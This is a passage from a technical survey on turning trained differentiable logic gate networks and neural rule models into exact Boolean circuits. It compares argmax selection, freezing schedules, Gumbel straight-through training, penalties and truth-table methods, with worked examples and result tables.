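To classify an image, the network divides the neurons of its last layer into one group per class, adds up the outputs in each group, and picks the class with the highest total. After argmax selection, every neuron is a single gate, so each total is the number of 1s in the group.

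### Changing the gate and changing the values

Discretization replaces each mixture with one gate and graded values with 0 and 1. In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) separates the effects of these two changes by also testing an intermediate network, in which every neuron has a single gate but still computes with graded values. The *selection gap* is the accuracy lost in going from the soft model to this intermediate network, and the *computation gap* is the accuracy lost in going from there to the Boolean circuit.

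If a neuron has a weight of 0.7 on "and" and 0.3 on "or", and both its inputs are 0.6, soft "and" gives 0.36 and soft "or" gives 0.84. The mixture then outputs 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.504. Selecting "and" lowers the output to 0.36, and rounding the inputs to 1 then raises it to 1. Here rounding changes the output more than selecting the gate does.

The computation error is worst for inputs near 0.5. If both inputs are slightly above 0.5, soft "and" multiplies them to get about 0.25, but the crisp gate outputs 1, so the error is almost 0.75. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kim calculates an average error of 0.22 for "and" and "or", 0.17 for "exclusive or" and 0.25 for a gate that passes on one input.

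If the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, however, the soft and crisp versions of a gate agree, so a network of single gates produces only 0s and 1s in every layer and has no computation gap. The soft model has graded values between its layers only because its neurons are mixtures. Petersen and colleagues first convert their images to binary inputs, for example by testing whether a colour value exceeds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so any loss in their networks is a selection gap. Kim measured a computation gap of only about 0.2 percentage points on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, even with ordinary grey pixels. The gap is this small because 91% of the pixel values are below 0.1 or above 0.9.

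Selection can go wrong in a single neuron. In the example that Rüttgers and colleagues constructed, the weights are 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B":

| Inputs A, B | Soft neuron | "A" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Argmax selects "A", but rounding the neuron's outputs gives "A or B". The candidate gates overlap, so several gates with smaller weights can produce the same output where the gate with the largest weight produces a different one. Rüttgers and colleagues avoid the overlap by training four numbers per neuron, one for each row of the truth table, and rounding each at 0.5. This always selects the gate closest to the soft neuron.

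### Small losses late in training

In 2022, Petersen and colleagues reported that most neurons converge to one gate, and that discretization changed accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1 percentage points. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues applied small trees of gates across whole images and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 62% to 86%. They also plotted the accuracy of the soft model and the crisp circuit throughout training. The difference was substantial early on, when many neurons still mixed several gates, and very small near the end.

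Kim later found the same pattern in six-layer networks on binary MNIST images. The results depended on the temperature, which divides the trained values before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly. At temperatures up to 1, discretization did not measurably reduce accuracy at the end of training. At a temperature of 2, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points at the end of training, but by up to 24 points during training. The timing of discretization can therefore matter more than the method.

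Other recent measurements show that the small losses from 2022 and 2024 do not carry over to every deeper network. *Mind the Gap* found that discretization could lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 percentage points, and that the loss was larger and shrank more slowly in deeper networks. Its experiments had a default limit of 48 hours on a graphics processor, so longer training might have removed some of this loss. Rüttgers and colleagues made networks five times deeper and trained them on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Before discretization, their four-number version was only a few percent more accurate than the usual 16-weight convolutional network, but afterwards it was more than 1.3 times as accurate.

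None of these figures measures fidelity. On MNIST, accuracy is high enough to limit how often the circuit and the soft model can disagree. The largest 2022 circuit was 98.47% accurate, so if the soft model's accuracy was within 0.1 points of that, the two disagreed on at most about 3.2% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the largest 2022 circuit was 62% accurate, so even a soft model with exactly the same accuracy could in principle disagree with it on up to 76% of the images. Disagreement should be far lower in a network whose neurons have mostly settled, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish that.

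### The selected circuit and the best circuit

A circuit can match the soft model's accuracy and still be much worse than another circuit of the same size. Gerlach therefore compares the argmax circuit with the best possible circuit as well as with the soft model. The comparison uses risk, the expected loss on the task, and involves four risks: those of the trained soft model, the best possible soft model, the argmax circuit and the best possible circuit. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

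| Gap | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| training gap | trained soft model − best soft model | 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 |
| relaxation gap | best soft model − best circuit | 0.45 − 0.48 = −0.03 |
| discretization gap | argmax circuit − trained soft model | 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 |
| discrete optimality gap | argmax circuit − best circuit | 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 |

The first three gaps add up to the fourth. The training gap is never negative, because no soft model is better than the best one. The relaxation gap is never positive, because every circuit is also a soft model with weights of 0 and 1, so the best soft model is at least as good as the best circuit. The discretization gap can be positive or negative.

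If training gets stuck at a poor solution in which every neuron has all its weight on one gate, the discretization gap is zero because the soft model and the circuit are identical, but the discrete optimality gap may be large. As with DFOL's precision test, the circuit that does best on the task may not be the one that matches the model.

In practice, no one can calculate the discrete optimality gap of a large network, because finding the best circuit would mean searching through every possible one. *Mind the Gap* counts about $10^{462{,}382}$ possible circuits for an MNIST network with six layers of 64,000 neurons.

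### A thousand confident neurons

Gerlach proves that settled neurons do not guarantee that argmax selection is safe, though many researchers have treated them as a sign that it is. The proof uses a network that sums the outputs of $N$ neurons, each with a weight of $m/N$ on the constant 1 and the remaining weight on the constant 0.

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $m = 10$, every neuron puts 99% of its weight on the constant 0. Each soft output is 0.01, so the thousand outputs add up to 10. If 10 is the right answer, no soft model could do better. Argmax selects the constant 0 in every neuron, which reduces the total to 0. A circuit with the constant 1 in any ten neurons and the constant 0 in the other 990 would give the right answer.

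More confidence doesn't shrink the gap if the number of neurons grows with it. With 10,000 neurons that each put 99.9% of their weight on one gate, the soft total is still 10 and the crisp total is still 0. As $N$ increases, the entropy of each neuron's weights approaches zero, but the loss from discretization stays the same.

The effect on a decision can be large. If the total is the natural logarithm of the odds that an image shows a ship, the soft model's total of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1, while the circuit's total of 0 means even odds for the same image.

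Each rounding error here is only 0.01, but all of them have the same sign. If half of the neurons were 99% settled on 0 and the other half 99% settled on 1, the errors would cancel, and the soft total of 5 + 495 = 500 would equal the crisp total. A neuron's confidence limits the size of its error but does not determine the sign. Kim proves that if the top gate in a neuron has weight $w$, selecting it changes the output by at most $1-w$ for the same inputs. In a sum of neurons, these limits add up. For the thousand neurons, the limit is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is exactly the amount argmax loses when all the errors have the same sign.

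Drawing each gate at random according to its weights typically produces a circuit with around ten 1s. Argmax instead selects the circuit with only 0s, which is more likely than any other single circuit but has a probability of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

Selecting the gate closest to each soft neuron, as the four-number version does, would not help either. Every neuron outputs 0.01 whatever its inputs are, so the closest gate is the constant 0.

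Trained networks probably don't often look like this example. Petersen and colleagues counted the gates in a four-layer CIFAR-10 network in 2022 and found very few constant gates, and none in the last layer. But the same kind of loss can occur with other gates whenever many neurons have a small weight on alternatives that push a total in the same direction. In a classifier, this loss changes the answer only if some classes lose more than others. If every class total falls by 10, the same class still has the highest total.

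In this example, the training and relaxation gaps are both zero, so the whole loss appears as a discretization gap, which can be detected by running the soft model and the circuit on the same data. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure the finished circuit instead of relying on the neurons' confidence.

A high weight can also be left over from the start of training rather than learned. Petersen and colleagues start each neuron with about 90% of its weight on the gate that passes on its first input, because randomly initialized deep networks produce values close to 0.5 and hardly learn. In one of their larger CIFAR-10 networks, this raised accuracy from 76% to 85%.

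### Estimating what a gate costs

A better rule would choose gates by their effect on the task. The ideal version that Gerlach describes fixes the neurons one at a time. For each candidate gate, it calculates the average loss over all random draws of the remaining gates, then keeps the candidate with the lowest average. The final circuit is then at least as good as the average random draw.

For the thousand neurons with squared error and a correct total of 10, a random draw has an average loss of 9.9, while the argmax circuit has a loss of 100. The ideal rule does better than its guarantee, because it selects the constant 1 for about one in every hundred neurons and ends with exactly ten. In a real network, though, the number of ways to complete the circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the averages are impossible to calculate exactly.

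Gerlach replaces them with a first-order estimate:

$$S_i(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}\,\big(a_{i,k} - a_i\big)\right]$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the output $a_i$ of neuron $i$. The second is the change in that output if the neuron uses only gate $k$. If the slope is 0.2 and the output would rise from 0.93 to 1, the estimated increase in loss is 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014. Training already computes the slopes, so the estimate takes little extra computation.

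The experiments used two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Compact-S has one gate per convolutional neuron and can change its connections during training, while TreeLogicNet-S follows the 2024 design with trees of gates and fixed connections. Gerlach fixed one neuron at a time to its argmax gate, left the rest of the network soft, and recorded how much the loss changed. The table shows how well two quantities predicted the order of these changes, measured by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

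| Layer | Compact-S, entropy | Compact-S, estimate | TreeLogicNet-S, entropy | TreeLogicNet-S, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

Entropy is at best a moderate predictor, and it is almost useless in the fourth layer. The first-order estimate is better everywhere, though only slightly in the first layer of TreeLogicNet-S.

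Selecting whichever of the 16 gates has the lowest estimated loss works badly. For gates selected this way, the correlation between estimated and actual change in loss was negative in all four layers of Compact-S, between −0.24 and −0.63. In TreeLogicNet-S it ranged from −0.36 to 0.45. The estimate extends the current slope in a straight line, which is accurate only for small changes in a neuron's output. The argmax gate typically changes that output by about 0.002, whereas the gate with the lowest estimate changes it by about 0.65. Searching for the lowest estimate therefore favours large changes, for which the estimate is least reliable.

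Gerlach also tried accepting only the smallest of these changes. This seemed to beat argmax when selection and testing used the same images, but the advantage disappeared when they used different ones. A related problem appears in *Two-Stage Unit Tying for Simplifying Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026), which shrinks trained circuits by forcing some gates to a constant 0 or 1 and finds that the usual criteria for pruning neural networks are unreliable for such abrupt changes.

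Accurate predictions for single gates can still miss most of the error from fixing a whole circuit. In the thousand-neuron example with squared error, fixing one neuron to 0 lowers the total to 9.99 and raises the loss by 0.0001. A thousand such increases add up to 0.1, but fixing all the neurons together raises the loss by 100, so even a perfect test of each gate by itself would miss almost all of the increase. The first-order estimate is zero for every neuron because the soft model is at the minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero.

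### Freezing gates during training

Fixing gates gradually reduces this problem, because each new estimate accounts for the earlier choices. Gerlach's method, TaskFreeze, chooses each gate by argmax and uses the estimate only to decide when to fix it. Every 1,000 training steps, it updates a running average of the estimate for each neuron's argmax gate. A negative average means that fixing the gate should lower the loss, and TaskFreeze freezes the neuron once the average is negative three times in a row.

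Gerlach compared TaskFreeze with three other schedules and with ordinary argmax selection after training. The table shows the accuracy of the crisp circuits on CIFAR-10, in percent. The M networks are larger versions of the S networks.

| Schedule | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskFreeze | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 | 71.31 |
| all neurons at once | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 | 71.15 |
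| each neuron when its entropy settles | 64.11 | 68.47 | 59.97 | 70.95 |
| each layer when its entropy settles | 64.10 | 67.67 | 60.63 | 71.44 |
| argmax after training | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 | 70.49 |

Freezing began after 400,000 of 600,000 steps in the Compact networks and after 25,000 of 200,000 in the others. TaskFreeze beat taking the argmax after training by 0.8 to 1.7 points. But freezing every neuron at once came within 0.26 points of TaskFreeze, and on the S networks, which method did better depended on the starting step. TaskFreeze's careful timing therefore seems to add little.

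Layer-by-layer freezing was more sensitive to the set-up. On Compact-S, keeping the network's connections fixed once freezing began raised the result from 64.10% to 65.99%.

Gerlach suggests that the benefit comes from letting the network adapt to crisp values while it is still training. This is plausible for gradual schedules, in which the unfrozen neurons can compensate for the frozen ones, but less clear for freezing everything at once. The connections in the TreeLogicNet networks are fixed too, and Gerlach does not explain what could still adapt after every gate is frozen.

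The table contains only crisp accuracies, so it shows which schedule produces the most accurate circuit, but not how closely each circuit matches its soft model. Freezing also changes the model that the circuit should match. Once every gate is frozen and the inputs are binary, the trained network and the circuit are identical.

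## Training methods that narrow the gap before discretization

The freezing schedules that Gerlach compared prepare a soft model for discretization by changing the weights it learns. Other methods do this by penalizing intermediate weights, lowering a temperature, or making the network compute with hard choices during training.

### Penalizing in-between weights

A penalty is an extra term in the training loss that is zero only at the values discretization can produce. For neural DNF models these values are −6, 0 and 6, and Baugh and colleagues charge each weight

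$$|w|\cdot\big|6-|w|\big|$$

The penalty is highest midway between the allowed values, reaching 9 at 3 and −3. Weights of 2 and 4 both have a penalty of 8, but gradient descent pushes the 2 towards 0 and the 4 towards 6. The penalty therefore acts like a cut-off of 3 that the task loss can override.

This resistance probably explains why entangled nodes remain common despite the penalty. In the node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, each of the three smaller weights adds 8 to the penalty. Moving them to 0 or 6 would remove the penalty but change the node's outputs, since no single rule reproduces them. If the task depends on those outputs, training stops where the penalty and the task loss balance. A heavier penalty would move the weights to 0 or 6, but the node would then fit the task less well. In 2021, Cingillioglu and Russo chose to prune and threshold after training rather than use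 such penalties, because they wanted to modify the training as little as possible.

*ANDRE* uses several penalties. One is the entropy of its three weights on each possible condition (include, negate or leave out). Another concerns the variables. If $M$ is the expected number of conditions in a rule that mention a given variable, the penalty for that variable is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\cos 2\pi M\big)$$

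which is 0 when $M$ is a whole number and 1 halfway between two whole numbers. *ANDRE* warns that this periodic term can make training unstable if it has too much influence, and recommends a small coefficient. The direction of the push reverses at every half: a variable with $M = 0.45$ moves towards 0 and one with $M = 0.55$ towards 1, so a small step in training can turn the push around.

A whole number doesn't guarantee crisp conditions either. If two conditions mention a variable and each has an inclusion weight of 0.5, $M$ is 1 and the periodic penalty is zero, even though neither condition is clearly included or excluded. Only the entropy penalty detects this case. *ANDRE* also varies the strength of its penalties during training, so that the model can find stable rules before the constraints become strict. Extraction still relies on confidence thresholds, which *ANDRE* lists as a limitation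 because borderline weights can make the extracted rules sensitive to the choice of threshold.

### Cooling the soft model

Schedules can also harden the model itself. Cingillioglu and Russo gradually raised the parameter that turns a weighted sum into an "and" or an "or". More often, the schedule lowers a temperature. Baugh and colleagues learn soft cut-offs for measurements, using the form $\tanh((x-t)/T)$, where $T$ falls during training and stays between 1 and 0.1. A measurement 0.3 above the cut-off has a truth value of 0.29 at $T = 1$ and 0.995 at $T = 0.1$. But one only 0.01 above it still has a value of about 0.1 at the lowest temperature, so measurements close to the cut-off stay graded.

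In a mixture of gates, the temperature $\tau$ divides the trained numbers before the softmax. Suppose a neuron has two candidate gates whose numbers differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, they are 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the neuron is almost crisp even though its trained numbers are the same.

Cooling also slows learning. Kim derives the slope of the loss with respect to the trained number $z_j$ of gate $j$:

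$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \frac{\delta}{\tau}\, w_j\,(g_j - \bar h)$$

Here $\delta$ is the slope with respect to the neuron's output, $w_j$ is the gate's weight, $g_j$ is the gate's output and $\bar h$ is the mixture's output. At a low temperature, the losing gates have weights near zero, and the winning gate's output nearly equals the mixture's, so its bracket is near zero. In the example with two gates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes the slope about 430 times smaller. A neuron that cools too early is therefore likely to keep whichever gate is ahead at that point.

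### Training with one gate at a time

Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the network's answer and its loss, and a backward pass, which computes the slopes. With a *straight-through estimator*, the forward pass uses one gate per neuron, as the finished circuit will, while the backward pass uses the slopes of a soft mixture of gates. The temperature then affects only the slopes, because dividing all of a neuron's numbers by the temperature doesn't change which is largest.

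The simplest version always uses the gate with the largest weight. *Mind the Gap* adds random noise so that other gates get a turn. One training step for a neuron runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each of the 16 gates from the Gumbel distribution. This means picking $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computing $-\ln(-\ln u)$.
2. Add these random numbers to the trained numbers and select the gate with the highest sum.
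3. Compute the neuron's output with this gate alone and pass it to the next layer.
4. Once the loss is known, compute the slopes as if the neuron had output a softmax mixture of all 16 gates, with weights based on the same noisy sums divided by the temperature.
5. Adjust the trained numbers and discard the noise.

With Gumbel noise, the probability that a gate is selected equals its softmax weight at a temperature of 1. For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.7 on "and" and 0.3 on "or". The logarithms of these weights, −0.36 and −1.20, can serve as its trained numbers. If the two draws of $u$ are 0.3 and 0.8, the noise is −0.19 and 1.50, and the sums are about −0.54 and 0.30. The neuron is therefore an "or" gate in this step, despite the lower weight on "or". At a temperature of 1, the backward pass uses a mixture of 0.30 "and" and 0.70 "or". Over many steps with these weights, "and"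 is selected 70% of the time. After training, argmax selects the gate without noise.

*Mind the Gap* tested training with Gumbel noise on CIFAR-10, using networks of 12 layers with 256,000 neurons each. The noise reduced the gap by 98% compared with ordinary training. For example, a gap of 3 points would shrink to 0.06 points, or six of the 10,000 test images. In networks of other depths, the gap grew with the number of layers under ordinary training but stayed small with Gumbel noise. Networks trained with the noise also matched the best circuit from ordinary training in less than a quarter of the time, although the ordinary network was still improving when training stopped at 48 hours.

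The paper also counts "unused" gates, which are neurons whose weights remain about as spread out as those of a typical untrained neuron. They made up 49.81% of the ordinary network and none of the network with Gumbel noise. Most were in the early layers, which suggests that the learning signal faded before it reached them. *Mind the Gap* started its ordinary networks from random weights. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues introduced an initialization that favours gates that pass on their first input, which was meant to prevent this fading. Gumbel noise might show a smaller benefit when compared with networks that use this initialization.

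### Separating the noise from the hard choice

*Mind the Gap* attributes the smaller gap mainly to smoothing. Training with noise minimizes the average loss over many nearby settings of the weights, and this average is high where the loss rises steeply on all sides. In the paper's derivation, the noise acts approximately like a penalty of $\pi^2/(12\tau^2)$ times the total curvature of the loss. Rounding the weights should do less harm to a solution in a flat region. However, the derivation omits terms of order $1/\tau^3$, which are small only at high temperatures, where the predicted smoothing is also weak. The formula is not a reliable approximation at a temperature of 0.25, which gave the fastest training.

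Kim tested this explanation by training networks with and without noise, and with either a mixture of gates or a single gate in the forward pass. The next table gives the selection gap of six-layer networks on binary MNIST images at a temperature of 2, in percentage points. The last two columns show the crisp circuit's lowest accuracy across five temperatures from 0.05 to 2.

| Forward pass | Noise | Final gap | Largest gap during training | Lowest accuracy, MNIST | Lowest accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
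|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixture | no | 0.6 | 24 | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| mixture | yes | 2.1 | 40 | 85.6% | 52.6% |
| single gate | no | 0 | 0 | 97.1% | 50.9% |
| single gate | yes | 0.0 | 1.1 | 51.0% | 18.9% |
| single gate with CAGE | no | 0 | 0 | 98.1% | 57.6% |
| single gate with CAGE | yes | 0.0 | 2.2 | 98.2% | 58.0% |

A network that uses single gates without noise cannot have a selection gap, because it selects gates the same way during and after training. The two noisy networks without CAGE are more informative. Both use the same noise, but the largest gap is 40 points with a mixture of gates and 1.1 points with a single gate. This is strong evidence that choosing a single gate during training closes the gap, at least in these networks.

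Kim's explanation is that a neuron in a mixture can output 0.5 by blending two gates, which may suit the task even if neither gate works alone. Noise seems to encourage this blending. At a temperature of 1, 45% to 66% of the neurons in each layer of the noisy mixture had more than 90% of their weight on one gate, compared with 84% to 93% in the network with single gates and no noise.

*Mind the Gap* found that noise narrowed the gap when the forward pass used a mixture, while Kim found that it widened the gap. Their networks differ in depth and data. Kim also leaves the noise on when scoring the training version of a network, which may add to the measured gap. In both papers, noisy networks had smaller gaps with a hard forward pass than with a mixture.

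Using noise to select a single gate can fail at low temperatures. In Kim's MNIST experiments, accuracy fell from about 98% at temperatures of 0.5 and above to about 50% at 0.05. At low temperatures, the backward pass gives almost all of the learning signal to the gate that the noise has just selected, so a poor gate selected early by chance can become hard to replace. But *Mind the Gap* trained this kind of network at a temperature of 0.05 and reached 56.6% on CIFAR-10. The network took about 600,000 steps to get within a percentage point of that accuracy, whereas Kim stopped after 60,000. Very slow learning may therefore explain part of Kim's drop in accuracy, although the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

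Kim's remedy is CAGE, short for Confidence-Adaptive Gradient Estimation, which sets the temperature of the backward pass automatically. It takes the largest softmax weight of every neuron, averages these over the network and smooths the average over time. If the result is $c$, the temperature is

$$\tau = 3 - 2.5\cdot\frac{c - 1/16}{1 - 1/16}$$

At $c = 0.25$, near the start of training, this gives 2.5, and all gates receive some learning signal. At $c = 0.9$ it gives 0.77, and neurons that have nearly settled can finish settling quickly. The forward pass still uses single gates, so CAGE does not reopen the gap.

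CAGE mainly removes the need to tune the temperature. Kim also reports the range of each method's accuracy across the five temperatures, which can be added to the lowest accuracy to get the highest. On CIFAR-10, the highest is between 58.0% and 58.6% for all six methods, so a mixture at a well-chosen temperature produces about as accurate a circuit as single gates do.

### Freezing layers while the rest adapts

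Straight-through training applies a hard choice to every neuron at every step. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) instead discretize the network one layer at a time. Their method, adaptive discretization, tracks the average entropy of the first layer's weights. When the entropy stops changing, the method applies argmax selection to the whole layer, freezes it and moves on to the next. The later layers then train on inputs of exactly 0 and 1, as in the finished circuit.

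They freeze only the convolutional layers, which apply the same small gates across the whole image and settle early and somewhat erratically. The other layers settle steadily without being frozen and stay soft until training ends.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of frozen layers in a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. The gap shrank with each additional frozen layer, but freezing every layer did not produce the most accurate circuit. They suggest that early freezing leaves the network too little capacity to keep learning. The remaining soft layers are less of a problem than they would be in an ordinary network, because the frozen layers below them don't pass on rounding errors.

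They also compared their method with Gumbel noise over a range of noise settings, and theirs always gave the more accurate circuit. They argue that noise doesn't resemble the errors that discretization makes. Training with four layers frozen was also 1.8 times as fast as training the fully soft network, whereas noise adds computation to every step.

Adaptive discretization appears to have raised accuracy from 65.6% to 67.1% on the small network and from 72.1% to 72.6% on the large one. A well-tuned fixed schedule could match it, so the benefit does not depend on detecting exactly when a layer settles. In Gerlach's comparison of schedules on Compact-S, the network that follows this design, however, layer-by-layer freezing did no better than argmax selection after training.

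### Changing what a neuron learns

The four-number neurons of Rüttgers and colleagues keep the forward pass soft but always round to the closest gate. They also strengthen the gradients used in training. An ordinary neuron has a weight for each of the 16 gates, and every gate has an opposite, such as "A" and "not A". When input A rises, one of these outputs rises and the other falls, so equal weights on both cancel and no gradient reaches the layers below. In an ordinary network with random starting weights, the gradients shrank to about $10^{-34}$ over 40 layers. With four-number neurons they still shrank to about $10^{-16}$, so Rüttgers and colleagues also start each neuron close to the gate that passes on its first input. When they started neurons near "and" or "or" instead, the discretization error grew much larger as they added layers.

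In these networks, another temperature divides the class totals before they become probabilities. Rüttgers and colleagues varied it in networks with three times the usual depth on CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy before and after discretization, in percent:

| Output temperature | 16 weights, soft | 16 weights, circuit | Four numbers, soft | Four numbers, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.21 | 12.48 | 26.53 | 18.64 |
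| 10 | 28.02 | 25.49 | 29.13 | 27.05 |
| 30 | 30.99 | 31.02 | 32.33 | 32.46 |
| 100 | 21.52 | 21.52 | 24.75 | 24.81 |
| 300 | 14.85 | 14.84 | 18.25 | 18.25 |

At a temperature of 3, the network with 16 weights per neuron lost 13.7 points of accuracy when rounded, and the network with four numbers per neuron lost 7.9. Choosing the closest gate for each neuron therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole network stays accurate, possibly because a low temperature turns small differences between class totals into confident answers, so the soft network can do well by relying on fractions that rounding removes. At temperatures of 30 and above, neither network lost measurable accuracy, and the four-number network was already more accurate before rounding.

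### Binarized weights for tabular data

The same choice between soft and hard training arises in rule learning for tabular data. One early technique, random binarization, rounds weights at random during training so that the continuous and discrete versions of the network behave alike. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) introduced a different technique, gradient grafting, for its Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL).

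Gradient grafting runs the network twice in each step, once with continuous weights and once with the same weights rounded to 0 or 1. If $\hat Y$ is the continuous output, $\bar Y$ is the discrete output and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the update uses

$$\frac{\partial L(\bar Y)}{\partial \bar Y}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat Y}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor comes from the discrete network and describes how its output should change. The second comes from the continuous network and describes how the weights affect the output.

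Suppose the right output is 1, the continuous network gives 0.9 and the discrete one gives 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the first factor is −0.1 in ordinary training and −1 with grafting. The update is ten times as large with grafting because it uses the error of the crisp rules. If the continuous network gives 0.4 and the discrete one correctly gives 1, the first factor is zero and the weights don't change. The loss therefore measures the accuracy of the crisp rules, not their agreement with the soft model.

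The discrete network can't supply the second factor because, as *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) points out, its slopes are zero in most directions when all weights and inputs are 0 or 1. For example, if two of the three conditions in a product are false, changing any one condition leaves the product at 0. The paper also notes that grafting makes training more complex.

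Grafting still needs the two networks to stay close. According to *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), grafting is more likely to fail as the number of logical layers increases, because the difference between the continuous and discrete outputs grows with each layer. The slopes then come from a function that the discrete network no longer resembles. The straight-through networks in Kim's 2026 experiments limit this drift because they have only one forward pass, in which each layer receives the previous layer's crisp outputs.

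### Agreement, accuracy and equivalence

The gap alone is a poor measure of the crisp model's quality. In the CIFAR-100 results, the networks with 16 weights had practically no gap at output temperatures of 30 and 300, but their circuits were 31.0% accurate at one and 14.8% at the other. A researcher who wants the best circuit should compare circuits directly, and may prefer one that differs from its soft model. A researcher who wants to explain a soft model already in use cares more about how closely the crisp model matches it, but most of these training methods can't help because they produce a new soft model instead of describing the old one.

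Equivalence on all inputs is a stronger requirement than either, and no accuracy score can establish it. For a logic gate network with binary inputs, we can calculate how settled the neurons would have to be. Suppose every neuron has at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight on one gate. In the first layer, a soft output differs from the crisp one by at most $\varepsilon$. In the second layer, the error is at most the sum of the errors in the neuron's two inputs plus another $\varepsilon$, or $3\varepsilon$. The limit is $7\varepsilon$ in the third layer and $(2^L-1)\varepsilon$ after $L$ layers.

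Kim's MNIST networks have up to six layers of 64,000 neurons, so each of the ten class totals adds up 6,400 outputs. With six layers, a total can be off by at most $6{,}400 \times 63\,\varepsilon$, or about $403{,}000\,\varepsilon$. The crisp totals are whole numbers, so any lead is at least 1. The soft model must choose the same class if every total is off by less than one half, which this bound guarantees only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0000012. Every neuron would need roughly 99.9999% of its weight on one gate, far more than the 90% at which Kim counts a neuron as committed. This is a worst-case limit, and errors in real networks partly cancel, so a network whose neurons fall short of 99.9999% may still agree with its circuit on every input, although its weights alone don't prove that it does.

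A network trained with single gates and no noise meets the requirement trivially if its inputs are binary, because it already is the circuit.

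## Models restricted so that exact rules can be read off

Some models keep their continuous weights but can still be described by exact rules. Their designers restrict each unit before training so that a finite calculation can establish what the unit does, either by running it on every possible input or by testing rules about it one at a time.

### Listing every input

Take a unit with three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. It computes $h_1 = \max(0, a+b-1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, c-a)$, and it outputs 1 if $0.7h_1 + 0.9h_2$ is above 0.5. Three inputs have only eight combinations, so we can run the unit on all of them:

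| $a, b, c$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

The four rows with output 1 amount to $(a \wedge b) \vee (\neg a \wedge c)$, or "if $a$ then $b$, otherwise $c$". This formula is exact, and finding it didn't require rounding 0.7 or 0.9. Unlike disentanglement, the method doesn't require the unit to be a weighted sum. *LogicNets* (2020), which turns neural networks into very fast circuits, also relies on the fact that a table can replace any neuron, however complex, if its inputs and outputs have a fixed number of bits.

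The number of rows is $2^n$ for $n$ input bits. The last column assumes a computer that tests a million rows per second.

| Input bits | Rows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 36,500 years |
| 784 (a small black-and-white image) | $10^{236}$ | impossible |

*Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) gives the counts for 6 and 20 bits and warns that 6 bits per neuron are too few for complicated datasets.

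Benamira and colleagues introduced Truth Table nets, which keep $n$ small by design. *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (2023) describes how their units replace the filters in a convolutional network. A filter looks at one small patch of the input at a time. If the patch has nine binary values, the table has 512 rows, whatever the size of the image. Each unit becomes a Boolean formula, and together the formulas represent the whole network.

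But the formulas for later layers refer to the outputs of earlier units. If a unit has six inputs, and each comes from another unit with six inputs of its own, the result can depend on 36 original inputs. A single table over those inputs would need about 69 billion rows. So small tables make each step exact, but the whole network may still be hard to follow.

The 2023 system, TT-rules, also shortens the rules. It builds human knowledge into the truth tables, then uses correlations between rules to reduce their number. The second step can weaken the guarantee that the rules match the network on all inputs. Two rules may agree on every case in a dataset but differ on a new one, so treating them as interchangeable preserves the match only if the correlation always holds.

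### Missing rows and larger units

Some methods build a unit's truth table from data instead of running the unit on every combination of inputs. The tables in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) can lack rows for combinations that don't occur in the dataset. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) treats such rows as "don't care" and looks for the shortest formula that agrees with the rest.

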